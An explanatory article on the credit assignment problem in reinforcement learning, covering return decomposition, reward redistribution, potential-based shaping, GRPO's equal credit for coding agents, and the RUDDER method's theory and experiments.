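# Return Decomposition and the Retrospective Redistribution of Sparse Rewards to Earlier Actions

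## One final reward and many earlier actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as when a chess program wins or loses a game or a coding program's patch passes or fails its tests. That single number does not show which of the dozens of earlier decisions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) starts from his question.

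Return decomposition is one family of solutions. After an episode ends, these methods predict its result from the complete record and split the prediction into contributions from the individual steps. Reward redistribution then gives each step its contribution as a reward, in place of the late reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) presented both as new concepts. Other researchers have divided the final result in quite different ways, including with attention weights, averages borrowed from game theory, and language models that read the transcript and judge each turn.

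### A coding episode in four turns

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. Suppose someone asks one to fix a bug. It opens the right file, makes a bad edit, repairs the edit and submits. The tests pass, so the agent earns a reward of 1. If they had failed, it would have earned 0.

Each of the four moves is a turn, which is one complete model response, including its tool call. The run from request to submission is an episode. The state sₜ is the situation before turn t (here the files and the conversation so far), and the action aₜ is what the agent does in that state. The policy π gives every possible action a probability π(a | s); for a coding agent, the policy is the language model. The outcome reward R is the single score at the end. The return G is the sum of all rewards in the episode, and since this episode has only one reward, G = R = 1.

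The remaining terms are averages over what might happen next:

- The value V(s) is the return that the policy collects on average when it carries on from state s. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is simply the chance of success.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

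All three belong to a particular policy. A stronger model in front of the same half-broken file has a higher V.

Suppose the coding agent's chance of success is 0.4 at the start and 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four turns. The environment is deterministic, so the same edit to the same files always has the same effect, and the tests always return the same result. All the uncertainty comes from the agent, which samples its actions. The chance after the repair is 0.9 rather than 1 because the agent sometimes keeps editing code that already works and breaks it.

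### How one score updates every turn

Much of the training of language-model agents rests on the policy gradient. The trainer runs the policy, attaches a number to each action, and shifts the model's parameters so that actions with positive numbers become more likely and actions with negative numbers less likely. In symbols, the update follows

g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely, and Ψₜ is the number attached to it. Credit assignment is the choice of Ψₜ.

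Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list six candidates. The crudest is the total reward of the episode, which is the same for every action. The others are the reward that follows the action, that reward minus a baseline, Q, the advantage, and the change in V from one state to the next plus any reward received on the way. If V and Q are exact, all six give the same update on average but differ in noise. The advantage comes close to the lowest possible variance. The total reward mixes each action's effect with the effects of everything before and after it, and its noise grows with the length of the episode.

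Using the advantage requires an estimate of V. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network for this purpose, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping that network. It costs a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because usually only the last token (a token is a word fragment, the unit in which the model writes) receives a score, and the network has to be accurate at every token. GRPO lets the policy attempt the same task several times instead and compares the attempts:

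Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token of attempt i then receives the same Âᵢ. The *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 attempts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors, since an attempt's advantage is meaningful only relative to the other attempts in its group. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) attributes this weakness to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

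DeepSeek's researchers built GRPO for mathematics problems that a model answers in one response. When applied to an agent, it gives every turn of an episode the same advantage, including the clumsy turns. Suppose the coding agent tries to fix its bug ten times and succeeds four times, so the group mean is 0.4. Each turn of the successful episode above gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and each turn of a failed episode gets −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.49, gives about 1.22 and −0.82, but the unscaled numbers are easier to follow.

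| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance after | Equal credit (GRPO, unscaled) | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Repairs the edit | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Submits | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The last column shows the change in value at each turn, and its entries add up to 0.6. The changes always sum to the final result minus the starting value, here 1 − 0.4, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. GRPO assigns the full 0.6 to each of the four turns, while the changes in value divide it among them.

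Over many episodes, equal credit points the right way on average, even though in the second row it rewards the agent for breaking the code. When the agent makes this bad edit in this state, 30% of episodes succeed and give the edit +0.6, and 70% fail and give it −0.4, for an average of −0.10. The average credit across all the actions the agent might take in that state, where its chance of success is 0.6, is +0.20. The bad edit is therefore 0.30 below average, which is exactly its advantage of −0.30. The shared +0.20 drops out of the expected update because the action probabilities must sum to one, so pushing them all up equally changes nothing.

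Equal credit is noisy. Any single episode gives the bad edit +0.6 or −0.4, although its average is −0.10, and detecting a difference of 0.30 takes many episodes. An exact V isolates the bad edit only if each turn's credit is the change in V across that turn. Subtracting V at each state from the final result, one of the standard estimators in Schulman and colleagues, gives the four turns +0.6, +0.4, +0.7 and +0.1. The bad edit still gets positive credit, because the later repair counts in its favour.

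That difference is exact when V is exact, but nobody has the exact V of a coding agent. An error in V biases the update, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise, but a biased update can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it gets.

In the coding example, each change in value equals the advantage of the agent's action because the environment is deterministic. If the test server crashed at random after the repair, the chance of success would fall during a turn in which the agent did nothing wrong. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates such effects from the agent's by treating the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves are the random transitions. The return of an episode is then the average return from the start, plus the effects of the agent's actions, plus the effects of nature's moves. A change in value combines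 the effects of both players.

### How long the episodes are

Agent episodes are usually much longer than four turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, gives typical lengths of 20 to more than 100 turns on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and 50 to 100 turns on OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer. Episodes use 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens on SWE-bench and 200,000 to a million on OSWorld. A school mathematics problem, by comparison, takes one turn and a few hundred tokens. Zhang gives no source for the individual ranges, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. One SWE-bench set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit of information about all of those tokens.

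It is uncertain how much worse the noise gets as episodes grow longer. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action at 100 turns is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. But Zhang later says in the same survey that no universal multiplier exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of episodes and how the actions' effects on the update correlate. The later claim is safer to rely on. As evidence of real damage, Zhang cites the RAGEN experiments, in which agents trained with episode-level rewards fell into repeating the same safe behaviour, which the experimenters called the echo trap.

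Most of the methods in Zhang's survey aim to improve on GRPO's equal credit. *VeriGate* (2026), for instance, criticizes GRPO for having no explicit mechanism for distinguishing between steps. But according to Zhang, researchers have tried credit methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. The agents that most need better credit work on episodes two to twenty times as long.

### Three things that "credit" can mean

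Whether the table's last column shows what each turn deserved depends on what the number is for, and researchers have not settled that. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six paraphrases of Minsky's question, find that they agree informally, and tabulate nine different formulas researchers have used to answer it.

Credit can be based on how well an action predicts the outcome. Suppose the coding agent runs the tests before it submits, and they pass. Anyone following the transcript would now strongly expect success. If the agent would have submitted the same code anyway, the test run only revealed that the code was good. A method that assigns credit when predicted success rises will still credit the test run, and may leave less credit for the repair that made the tests pass.

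Credit can also mean whatever number makes the policy improve fastest. By this standard, it doesn't matter whether a turn truly earned its share. The +0.20 that equal credit spreads over all actions in a state doesn't accurately describe any of them, but it does no harm to the average update. An agent can also reach the best policy while knowing very little about which actions mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which the first move alone decides the result, so every later move belongs to some optimal policy even though it contributes nothing.

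Finally, credit can mean causal influence, which is how the result would have differed had the agent acted otherwise. Pignatelli and colleagues see a trade-off between this and action values, which record a statistical association between actions and results. Action values are comparatively easy to learn but contain little information beyond what the task requires. Causal influence is much harder to learn from experience, but it is more robust to changes in the policy or the environment. Engineers also need it to understand why an agent failed.

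The three meanings are easy to confuse because the advantage fits all of them. It is a difference between two predictions, it is close to the best weight for the policy gradient, and *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) shows that one can interpret it as the causal effect of an action on the expected return. This holds for the true advantage, in a state that contains everything relevant. Practical methods use estimates, often from a transcript that omits part of the state, and an estimate can be good in one of the three respects and poor in another.

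Some researchers now test separately whether a method assigns credit correctly and whether that credit helps an agent learn. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses an artificial task in which an agent makes 100 two-way choices. The first choice selects a branch. On the "skill" branch, the last choice alone decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin flip at the second step decides the reward, whatever the agent does. The correct causal credit is known from the design, so the experimenters can check whether a method credits the first and last choices on the skill branch and only the first on the luck branch. They can then check whether an agent that learns from those credits comes to prefer the skill branch, where getting the last choice right brings twice the average reward of the luck branch.

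The causal meaning needs a definition precise enough to test. Credit is faithful when it equals the difference in expected outcome between taking the step and taking a stated alternative from the same state, so it depends on which alternative is stated. Suppose that, in the state before the bad edit, the coding agent makes one of two edits with equal probability, the bad one, which leaves a 0.3 chance of success, or a good one, which leaves 0.9. Compared with the agent's average behaviour, which has a 0.6 chance of success, the bad edit deserves −0.3, as in the table. It deserves −0.6 compared with the good edit, and +0.2 compared with a third edit that the agent almost never makes and that would leave only a 0.1 chance.

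How much a step matters also depends on which policy finishes the episode. Zhang's formal definition therefore includes both the policy that takes over after the replaced step and the check that scores the result. A stronger model that can repair the bad edit nearly every time loses almost no reward on average by making it.

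## When moving reward in time leaves the best policy unchanged

Spreading a reward over earlier steps doesn't change which policy is best, as long as every episode's total reward stays the same. A trainer could split the coding agent's reward of 1 across the four turns, and the best policy would remain the best even if the shares didn't reflect how much each turn contributed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built RUDDER on this guarantee.

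### Same totals, same best policy

Two decision problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return also matches for every episode, meaning every complete sequence of states and actions. A redistribution that keeps each episode's total reward the same satisfies the strict definition.

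The proof is short. The probability P(τ) that a policy produces episode τ depends on the policy and the environment, and moving rewards around alters neither. If G(τ) is the old total and G′(τ) the new one, then for every policy

Σ P(τ) G′(τ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ),

because the totals agree term by term. Every policy keeps its score, so the policy with the highest score keeps its place. This is RUDDER's Theorem 1. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for problems in which the agent observes only part of the state.

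The proof doesn't use any information about what each turn did. An equal split of 0.25 per turn meets its conditions, even though that rewards the coding agent for its bad edit. A scheme that gives the repair −5 and the submission +6 also meets them, provided its rewards sum to the original return in failed episodes too. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that a method assigns credit faithfully.

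The guarantee also concerns only which policy is best, and training may never find that policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that convergence is difficult to prove because learning can settle at stable points that are not optimal.

### The redistribution that leaves nothing for later

Some redistributions are much easier to learn from than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero. Under the original rewards, a coding agent that has just opened the right file still has an expected reward of 0.6 to come. Under an optimal redistribution, it has already received that 0.6, and its remaining rewards have an expected sum of zero.

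This condition fixes the rewards. Let hₜ be the expected reward for step t. Because the original problem pays only at the end, the expected total of an episode, judged just after step t, is Q(sₜ, aₜ). Redistribution preserves the total, so the same number must equal the rewards paid so far plus the expected future rewards. If the future rewards are zero,

h₁ + … + hₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ).

Subtracting the same equation for step t − 1 gives

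hₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The converse also holds, so the two conditions are equivalent (Theorem 2). If each reward is a difference of consecutive action values, the rewards after step t add up to the last Q minus Q(sₜ, aₜ). The last Q, averaged over all the ways the episode might continue, equals Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the expected sum of those rewards is zero.

In the coding example, the action values are the chances of success after each turn: 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. All four reward columns below have the same total, so Theorem 1 applies to each.

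| Turn | Original reward | Equal split | All on turn one | Difference of action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Repairs the edit | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Submits | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Opening the file raised the agent's chance of success by only 0.2, but the last column gives it a reward of 0.6. The other 0.4 is the agent's chance of success before it did anything. The changes in value add up to 0.6, so this 0.4 has to be included for the rewards to total 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add it to the first turn's reward by setting the action value before the first step to zero. Every other opening move would have received the same 0.4, so it does not favour any of them. But anyone who reads the column as a list of what each turn achieved will rate opening the file as highly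 as the repair.

The future reward is zero only on average. Suppose that after the bad edit the agent finds the repair a third of the time and otherwise ruins the project permanently. Its next reward is +0.6 in the first case and −0.3 in the second, so the expected reward is zero.

By Theorem 3, under an optimal redistribution, the average reward for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a) minus an offset that depends only on s. The offset is the average Q-value of the state-action pairs that lead to s. Because it is the same for every action in s, it doesn't change the actions' ranking or advantages. To compare two edits made in the same state, a trainer can therefore average the immediate reward each one received and ignore the rest of the episode.

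The offset also includes the effects of luck, such as a random crash of the test server. The crash lowers the reward for the next turn, because that reward is the change in action value from before the crash to after it, but the deduction is the same for every action the agent could take on that turn.

These rewards depend on the previous step as well as the current one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process cannot always express them, because its rewards may depend only on the current state and action. This limitation matters less for language models. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), a version of RUDDER for reasoning models, defines the state as the question plus all the text so far, so the state already includes the previous step.

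A harder limitation is that an agent's action values change as it improves, so a redistribution that was optimal for its earlier policy is no longer optimal, though the redistributed rewards still add up to the correct return.

### Potential-based shaping

An older method gives a similar guarantee by adding rewards rather than moving them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ(s), any function that assigns a number to each state, and pay the agent an extra

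F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when it moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel as the changes in value did, so the extra rewards of an episode add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that shaping must not reward cycles. If a coding agent received a bonus for each repair and no penalty for breaking the file, it could break and repair the same file all day. With potential-based shaping, the penalty for breaking the file cancels the bonus for repairing it. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that lacked this form. They also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. An equal split does not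 contradict this, because its shares depend on the final result, while their theorem covers rewards attached to single transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to characterise all transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the final potential has to be zero in episodes that end. Suppose the final potential were 0.5 for a tidy-looking patch and 0 otherwise. A policy that always writes tidy patches and succeeds 40% of the time would score 0.9, beating the 0.6 of an untidy policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

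If the potential is the coding agent's chance of success, and drops to zero after the episode ends, the shaped rewards are the changes in value from the first table. They total 0.6 instead of 1, but every episode from this start loses the same 0.4, so the ranking stays the same. Setting the starting potential to zero restores the 0.4 and reproduces the last column of the table.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of redistribution, and argue that it is generally not optimal because the original reward stays at the end. Shaping is optimal in this example only because the potential is the exact value function. A rougher potential serves as an initial estimate of the Q-values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose Q-values start at the potential.

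Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *PGPO* (2026), which estimates potentials from groups of attempts by multi-turn agents, states the classical guarantee only for fixed potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The potentials still cancel as long as the trainer subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent entered.

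### Credit that depends on later turns

Theorem 1 compares the total returns of policies. Many policy-gradient programs instead weight each action by the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step onwards, on the grounds that an action cannot affect rewards the agent has already received. Leaving out the earlier rewards reduces noise and is harmless for ordinary rewards.

To see why, take a reward rₖ from a step k before t. Its contribution to the update for step t is the average of rₖ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). If the events up to sₜ already determine rₖ, it is the same for every choice of aₜ and drops out, like the shared +0.20 under equal credit:

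rₖ Σ π(a | sₜ) ∇ log π(a | sₜ) = rₖ ∇ Σ π(a | sₜ) = rₖ ∇1 = 0.

If rₖ depends on aₜ, however, rₖ cannot be factored out of the sum. The average is then generally not zero, so dropping the term loses part of the learning signal.

An agent has two turns, and only its action in the second affects the outcome. In that turn, it makes a good edit with probability p and succeeds, or makes a bad edit and fails. If the whole reward is moved to turn one, that turn gets 1 when the later edit is good and 0 when it is bad. Each episode's total reward is unchanged, so the best policy is still to always make the good edit. But the reward-to-go at turn two is now zero whatever the agent does, so the update for that turn is zero. The action in turn one doesn't influence the reward, so its average update is zero too. If p is a logistic function of one parameter, the true gradient at p = 0.5 is p(1 − p) = 0.25.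 The gradient computed from the moved reward is 0, so the agent keeps making bad edits half the time.

Splitting the reward equally across turns does less harm. If every episode has four turns, the reward-to-go is the full outcome at turn one, three quarters of it at turn two, half at turn three and a quarter at turn four. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but the policy learns what to do at the last turn only a quarter as fast as it would from the full outcome.

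Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as causal if each expected reward depends only on events up to its own step. Theorem 1 does not require causality. If the rewards are causal and the totals match, the earlier rewards still average out, and the reward-to-go gives the correct gradient. RUDDER's preferred method, which takes differences between successive predictions, is causal. A language model that reads the finished transcript before scoring it can easily assign non-causal credit, for example by scoring turn one higher because turn two went well.

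Trainers can avoid the problem by weighting every action with the episode's full total, but then the redistribution has no effect. They can also weight each turn by its own reward only, as one of RUDDER's policy-gradient variants does. This relies on the redistribution being optimal or close to it. A correct total is not enough, because the original late reward also has the correct total, and this method would then give only the last turn a nonzero weight.

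*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* claims that its rewards are return-equivalent and also preserve the expected policy gradient. The method averages each credit over all episodes that pass through the same state and action. Averaging alone would not fix the problem for the two-turn agent, because its first turn would receive a steady 0.5 and its second would still receive nothing. The claim must therefore depend on how the method computes the credits before averaging them.

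### Discounting, totals and normalisation

RUDDER assumes γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at turn 100 is worth about 0.37 at the start of the episode, compared with 1 for the same reward at turn 1. Suppose one plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and both originally receive the reward at turn 100. If redistribution moves only the second plan's reward to turn 1, the second plan is worth 0.40 and the first 0.22, even though every undiscounted total is unchanged.

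When γ is below 1, the discounted sums have to match. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), which concerns power grids, proves a version of this for episodes cut into segments. If the discounted sum within each segment stays the same, so do the value of every policy and the set of optimal policies. Most work on reasoning models avoids the issue because it normally sets γ to 1, as Ielanskyi and colleagues remark.

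Totals also fail to match because estimates are imperfect. RUDDER corrects for this by adding the difference between the true return and the sum of the predicted contributions at the end. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains a conversational agent with a potential for each turn, and gives the final turn the outcome minus the credit already assigned. Both corrections restore the guarantee by moving the accumulated error to the end of the episode, so a poor estimator can leave the last step with a large reward or penalty that its action did not cause.

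Step bonuses without such a correction are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. With a bonus of 0.05 per turn, a failed episode of 30 turns earns 1.5, more than the 1.2 earned by succeeding in four turns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes in this way. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the dense reward functions language models write in Text2Reward and Eureka are not potential differences, so a bad one can change which policy is optimal.

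Ielanskyi and colleagues also apply the matching condition to GRPO, but their reasoning here looks mistaken. They multiply each token's update by a weight and require the weights in a response to sum to 1. GRPO meets this requirement because its weight is one over the response length. Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a fixed maximum length, does not, and they conclude that it changes the optimal policy. But Theorem 1 is about rewards, which a trainer adds up before weighting an action, while these weights apply directly to the actions. The policy gradient gives every token the full outcome, so dividing by a constant changes only the size of the update. Dividing by the response's own length changes the objective. Leaving the group baseline aside, it maximises outcome per token, so a 50% chance of success in 10 tokens scores higher than certain success in 100.

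GRPO's other division, by the standard deviation, can do more harm. Suppose four attempts all fail, and small shaping rewards leave them with totals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After normalisation, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34. The best of the four failures is therefore reinforced more strongly than the successful coding episode, whose advantage was 1.22. Making the shaping rewards ten times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

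Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. Agents received a reward of 10 for success. At each step they also predicted their next observation and received 0.1 times the improvement in their prediction score, so these extra rewards could not total more than 0.1 per episode. The program normalised individual steps, pooling up to 200 from four attempts. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the standard normalisation collapsed, and the household agents ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents without the prediction reward, but not above it.

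The collapse does not refute Ng and colleagues' theorem because, as Wang notes, the potential scored the policy's own predictions, which puts it outside the theorem's conditions. The evidence is also limited to one researcher's preprint about one kind of signal. But the cancellation follows from algebra, so it applies to any small step reward that supplies most of the variation in a group of failures, including one whose totals match exactly before the program normalises the steps.

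## RUDDER: reading credit from changes in a predicted return

An optimal redistribution rewards each step with the change in action value, but the action values are unknown. RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") estimates them by supervised learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network on finished episodes to predict each episode's return, then track its prediction as it processes an episode step by step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction at that step.

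### From finished episodes to step rewards

Every training episode has already ended, so the trainer knows its return and faces an ordinary regression problem. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. After each step t it outputs ĝₜ, its current prediction of the final return. The reward for the step is

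hₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁,

where the prediction before the first step is zero.

With perfect predictions, ĝₜ equals Q(sₜ, aₜ), and the coding agent receives the optimal rewards of 0.6, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A real network might predict 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The rewards are then 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. RUDDER adds the missing 0.2 as a correction after the last step. This correction covers both the network's errors and randomness in the reward, and you can't tell from its size which of the two caused it.

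The choice of an LSTM matters because subtracting consecutive predictions exposes small errors. A feed-forward network evaluates each state and action separately, so its prediction fluctuates even when nothing important has happened, and every fluctuation becomes a reward. An LSTM's prediction changes only when the contents of its memory cells change. Consecutive predictions also depend on nearly the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel in the difference.

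Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that ĝ is a value function, and report that they began by using an LSTM as a value function and failed. Early in an episode, the return is so uncertain that the network learns little from its errors. Prediction is easier near the end, and reducing the late errors teaches the network to store the early events on which the return depends. The prediction then changes at those events, even while it is still too inaccurate to serve as a value. They report seeing this in one of their artificial tasks, but they left the value-function results out of the paper.

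The Atari experiments used a "lessons replay buffer" because informative episodes are rare early in training. The buffer holds up to 128 stretches of play, each 512 steps long. A new stretch replaces the least important one if the network predicted the new stretch's return poorly or if that return is far from the buffer's average. Training samples the stretches with the largest errors most often. It starts only once the buffer holds at least 32 stretches and has received stretches with different returns, because the network can't learn what affects the return if every return is the same.

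Two of the eight parallel players also explore "safely" by choosing at random, for part of a game, among the actions to which the policy gives more than a minimum probability. The data from this exploration trains only the LSTM. The trainer mixes advantages computed from the redistributed rewards with ordinary advantages. The advantages from redistributed rewards get less weight as the error of the LSTM's final prediction grows, and none once that error reaches a fifth of the largest possible error.

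### Why differences of predictions

Contribution analysis divides a network's output among its inputs, whereas sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. An action can decide the result even when changing it slightly would have almost no effect.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other forms of contribution analysis. Integrated gradients moves gradually from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real input. Each input's share is its change multiplied by its average gradient along the way, and the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

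Both methods analyse the whole episode at once, which makes the credit non-causal and noisy. The coding agent's first turn could get more or less credit depending on how the fourth turned out. According to the paper's appendix, rewards from integrated gradients can vary more than the original late reward. Relevance propagation passes the original variance back to earlier steps, or adds new variance if it distributes the prediction instead of the actual return. Differences of predictions, by contrast, depend only on the past and move all the variance into the final correction.

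### When the last state explains the action away

A return predictor can be accurate and still give the decisive action no credit. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, carry it to a door and open the door to win a treasure. Each state includes a bit that switches on when the agent picks up the key and stays on afterward. A network that predicts the return at the end can read this bit from the last state, so it doesn't have to store when the bit changed. Its prediction then jumps at the end, and picking up the key gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. The same could happen with the coding agent if the predictor relies on the final test report and gives the repair no credit.

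To fix this, RUDDER feeds the network differences between consecutive states and actions. The key bit then appears only at the step where it changes, so the network has to store that event to predict the return, and its prediction changes at that step.

The theory behind this assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that later ones contain no information about earlier ones. Few real tasks satisfy this assumption. For example, the door opens only for an agent with the key, so a network that sees it open can infer the pick-up without having stored it. In the Atari experiments, the network received the current frame as well as the difference between frames, so later inputs could still reveal earlier events. Additional training terms penalised poor predictions at every step, which encouraged the network to store events early. The researchers still found explaining away in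 one game, Double Dunk.

### The artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of older methods, and ran 100 trials at each delay. They counted the episodes each method needed to learn the task, which usually meant reaching 90% of the best possible return. They ran RUDDER with a simplified LSTM and without the buffer or safe exploration, so these experiments don't test those two components.

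In the bomb grid, an agent starts some distance from a bomb that explodes at the end of the episode. Reaching and defusing it brings a large reward at the end, but only half the time. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, so moving away looks better at first. The task is hard for temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning, which update each estimate from the estimate one step later, so the effect of the final reward spreads back step by step. RUDDER was faster than Q-learning, Monte Carlo estimation (which averages complete returns) and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay.

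The Choice is hard for Monte Carlo estimation. The agent makes one decision at the start and then drifts through random states that add to or subtract from the final reward. One option carries a small bonus, which large random amounts obscure. At a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes on average, Monte Carlo 10,900 and Q-learning 66,100. At 35 steps, RUDDER needed 3,850, Monte Carlo 50,500 and Q-learning 383,400. (The table with these figures belongs to the appendix's account of the Choice, though its caption names the grid world.)

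The Trace-Back task compares RUDDER with potential-based shaping. Moving up and then right gives an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other opening gives a reward of 50 and nothing more. Later moves don't affect the reward. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed. Look-back advice is a form of shaping whose potential also depends on the action. For both look-back advice and ordinary shaping, the table shows the best result from three potentials, all of which the researchers built from RUDDER's redistribution.

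| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER (range of two versions) | 727–996 | 906–1,186 | 1,049–1,159 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

The main result of these experiments is that RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. The figures don't support the paper's claim that RUDDER is exponentially faster than the other methods. When the delay doubles from 10 to 20, Q-learning needs about four times as many episodes, which is closer to quadratic growth. The Trace-Back comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo estimation, which solves the task very fast according to the appendix. The comparison is therefore fair for methods that pass information backwards, but it doesn't show that RUDDER is the best way to solve the task.

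### Fifty-two Atari games

The larger test added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds and 200 million frames of training. Both methods used settings that the researchers had chosen for PPO alone. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. Even if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight, and at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time.

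RUDDER should help most in games where rewards come late, so the researchers singled out four such games. Final scores rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. Results in other games were mixed, with the score rising from 46,758 to 190,123 in Phoenix but falling from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero.

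The researchers traced most of the failures to the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and produced spurious rewards in Hero. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never found a reward to redistribute. The researchers list spurious rewards and very long sequences as general limits of the method, and add that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time. The Atari version avoided long sequences by cutting games into 512-step stretches and propagating training errors back through at most 128 steps. PPO's value network estimated the reward beyond the end of each stretch.

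Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer plots and videos as evidence that the credit itself made sense. In Bowling, the rewards moved to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, they moved to entering a room with treasure and then approaching the treasure. These are plausible causes of success, but nobody replayed the games with different actions to check. Zhang classifies learned predictors like RUDDER's as proxies for causal credit until someone calibrates them against such tests.

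### Align-RUDDER: credit from a handful of demonstrations

RUDDER needs successful episodes to learn from, but in a hard task an agent may never succeed by exploring. Human demonstrations can supply the successes, but there are usually few of them, and an LSTM needs many examples. Demonstrations are also all successful, so the trainer has to add random failures for contrast, and a network trained only on these extremes generalises poorly to episodes in between. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share.

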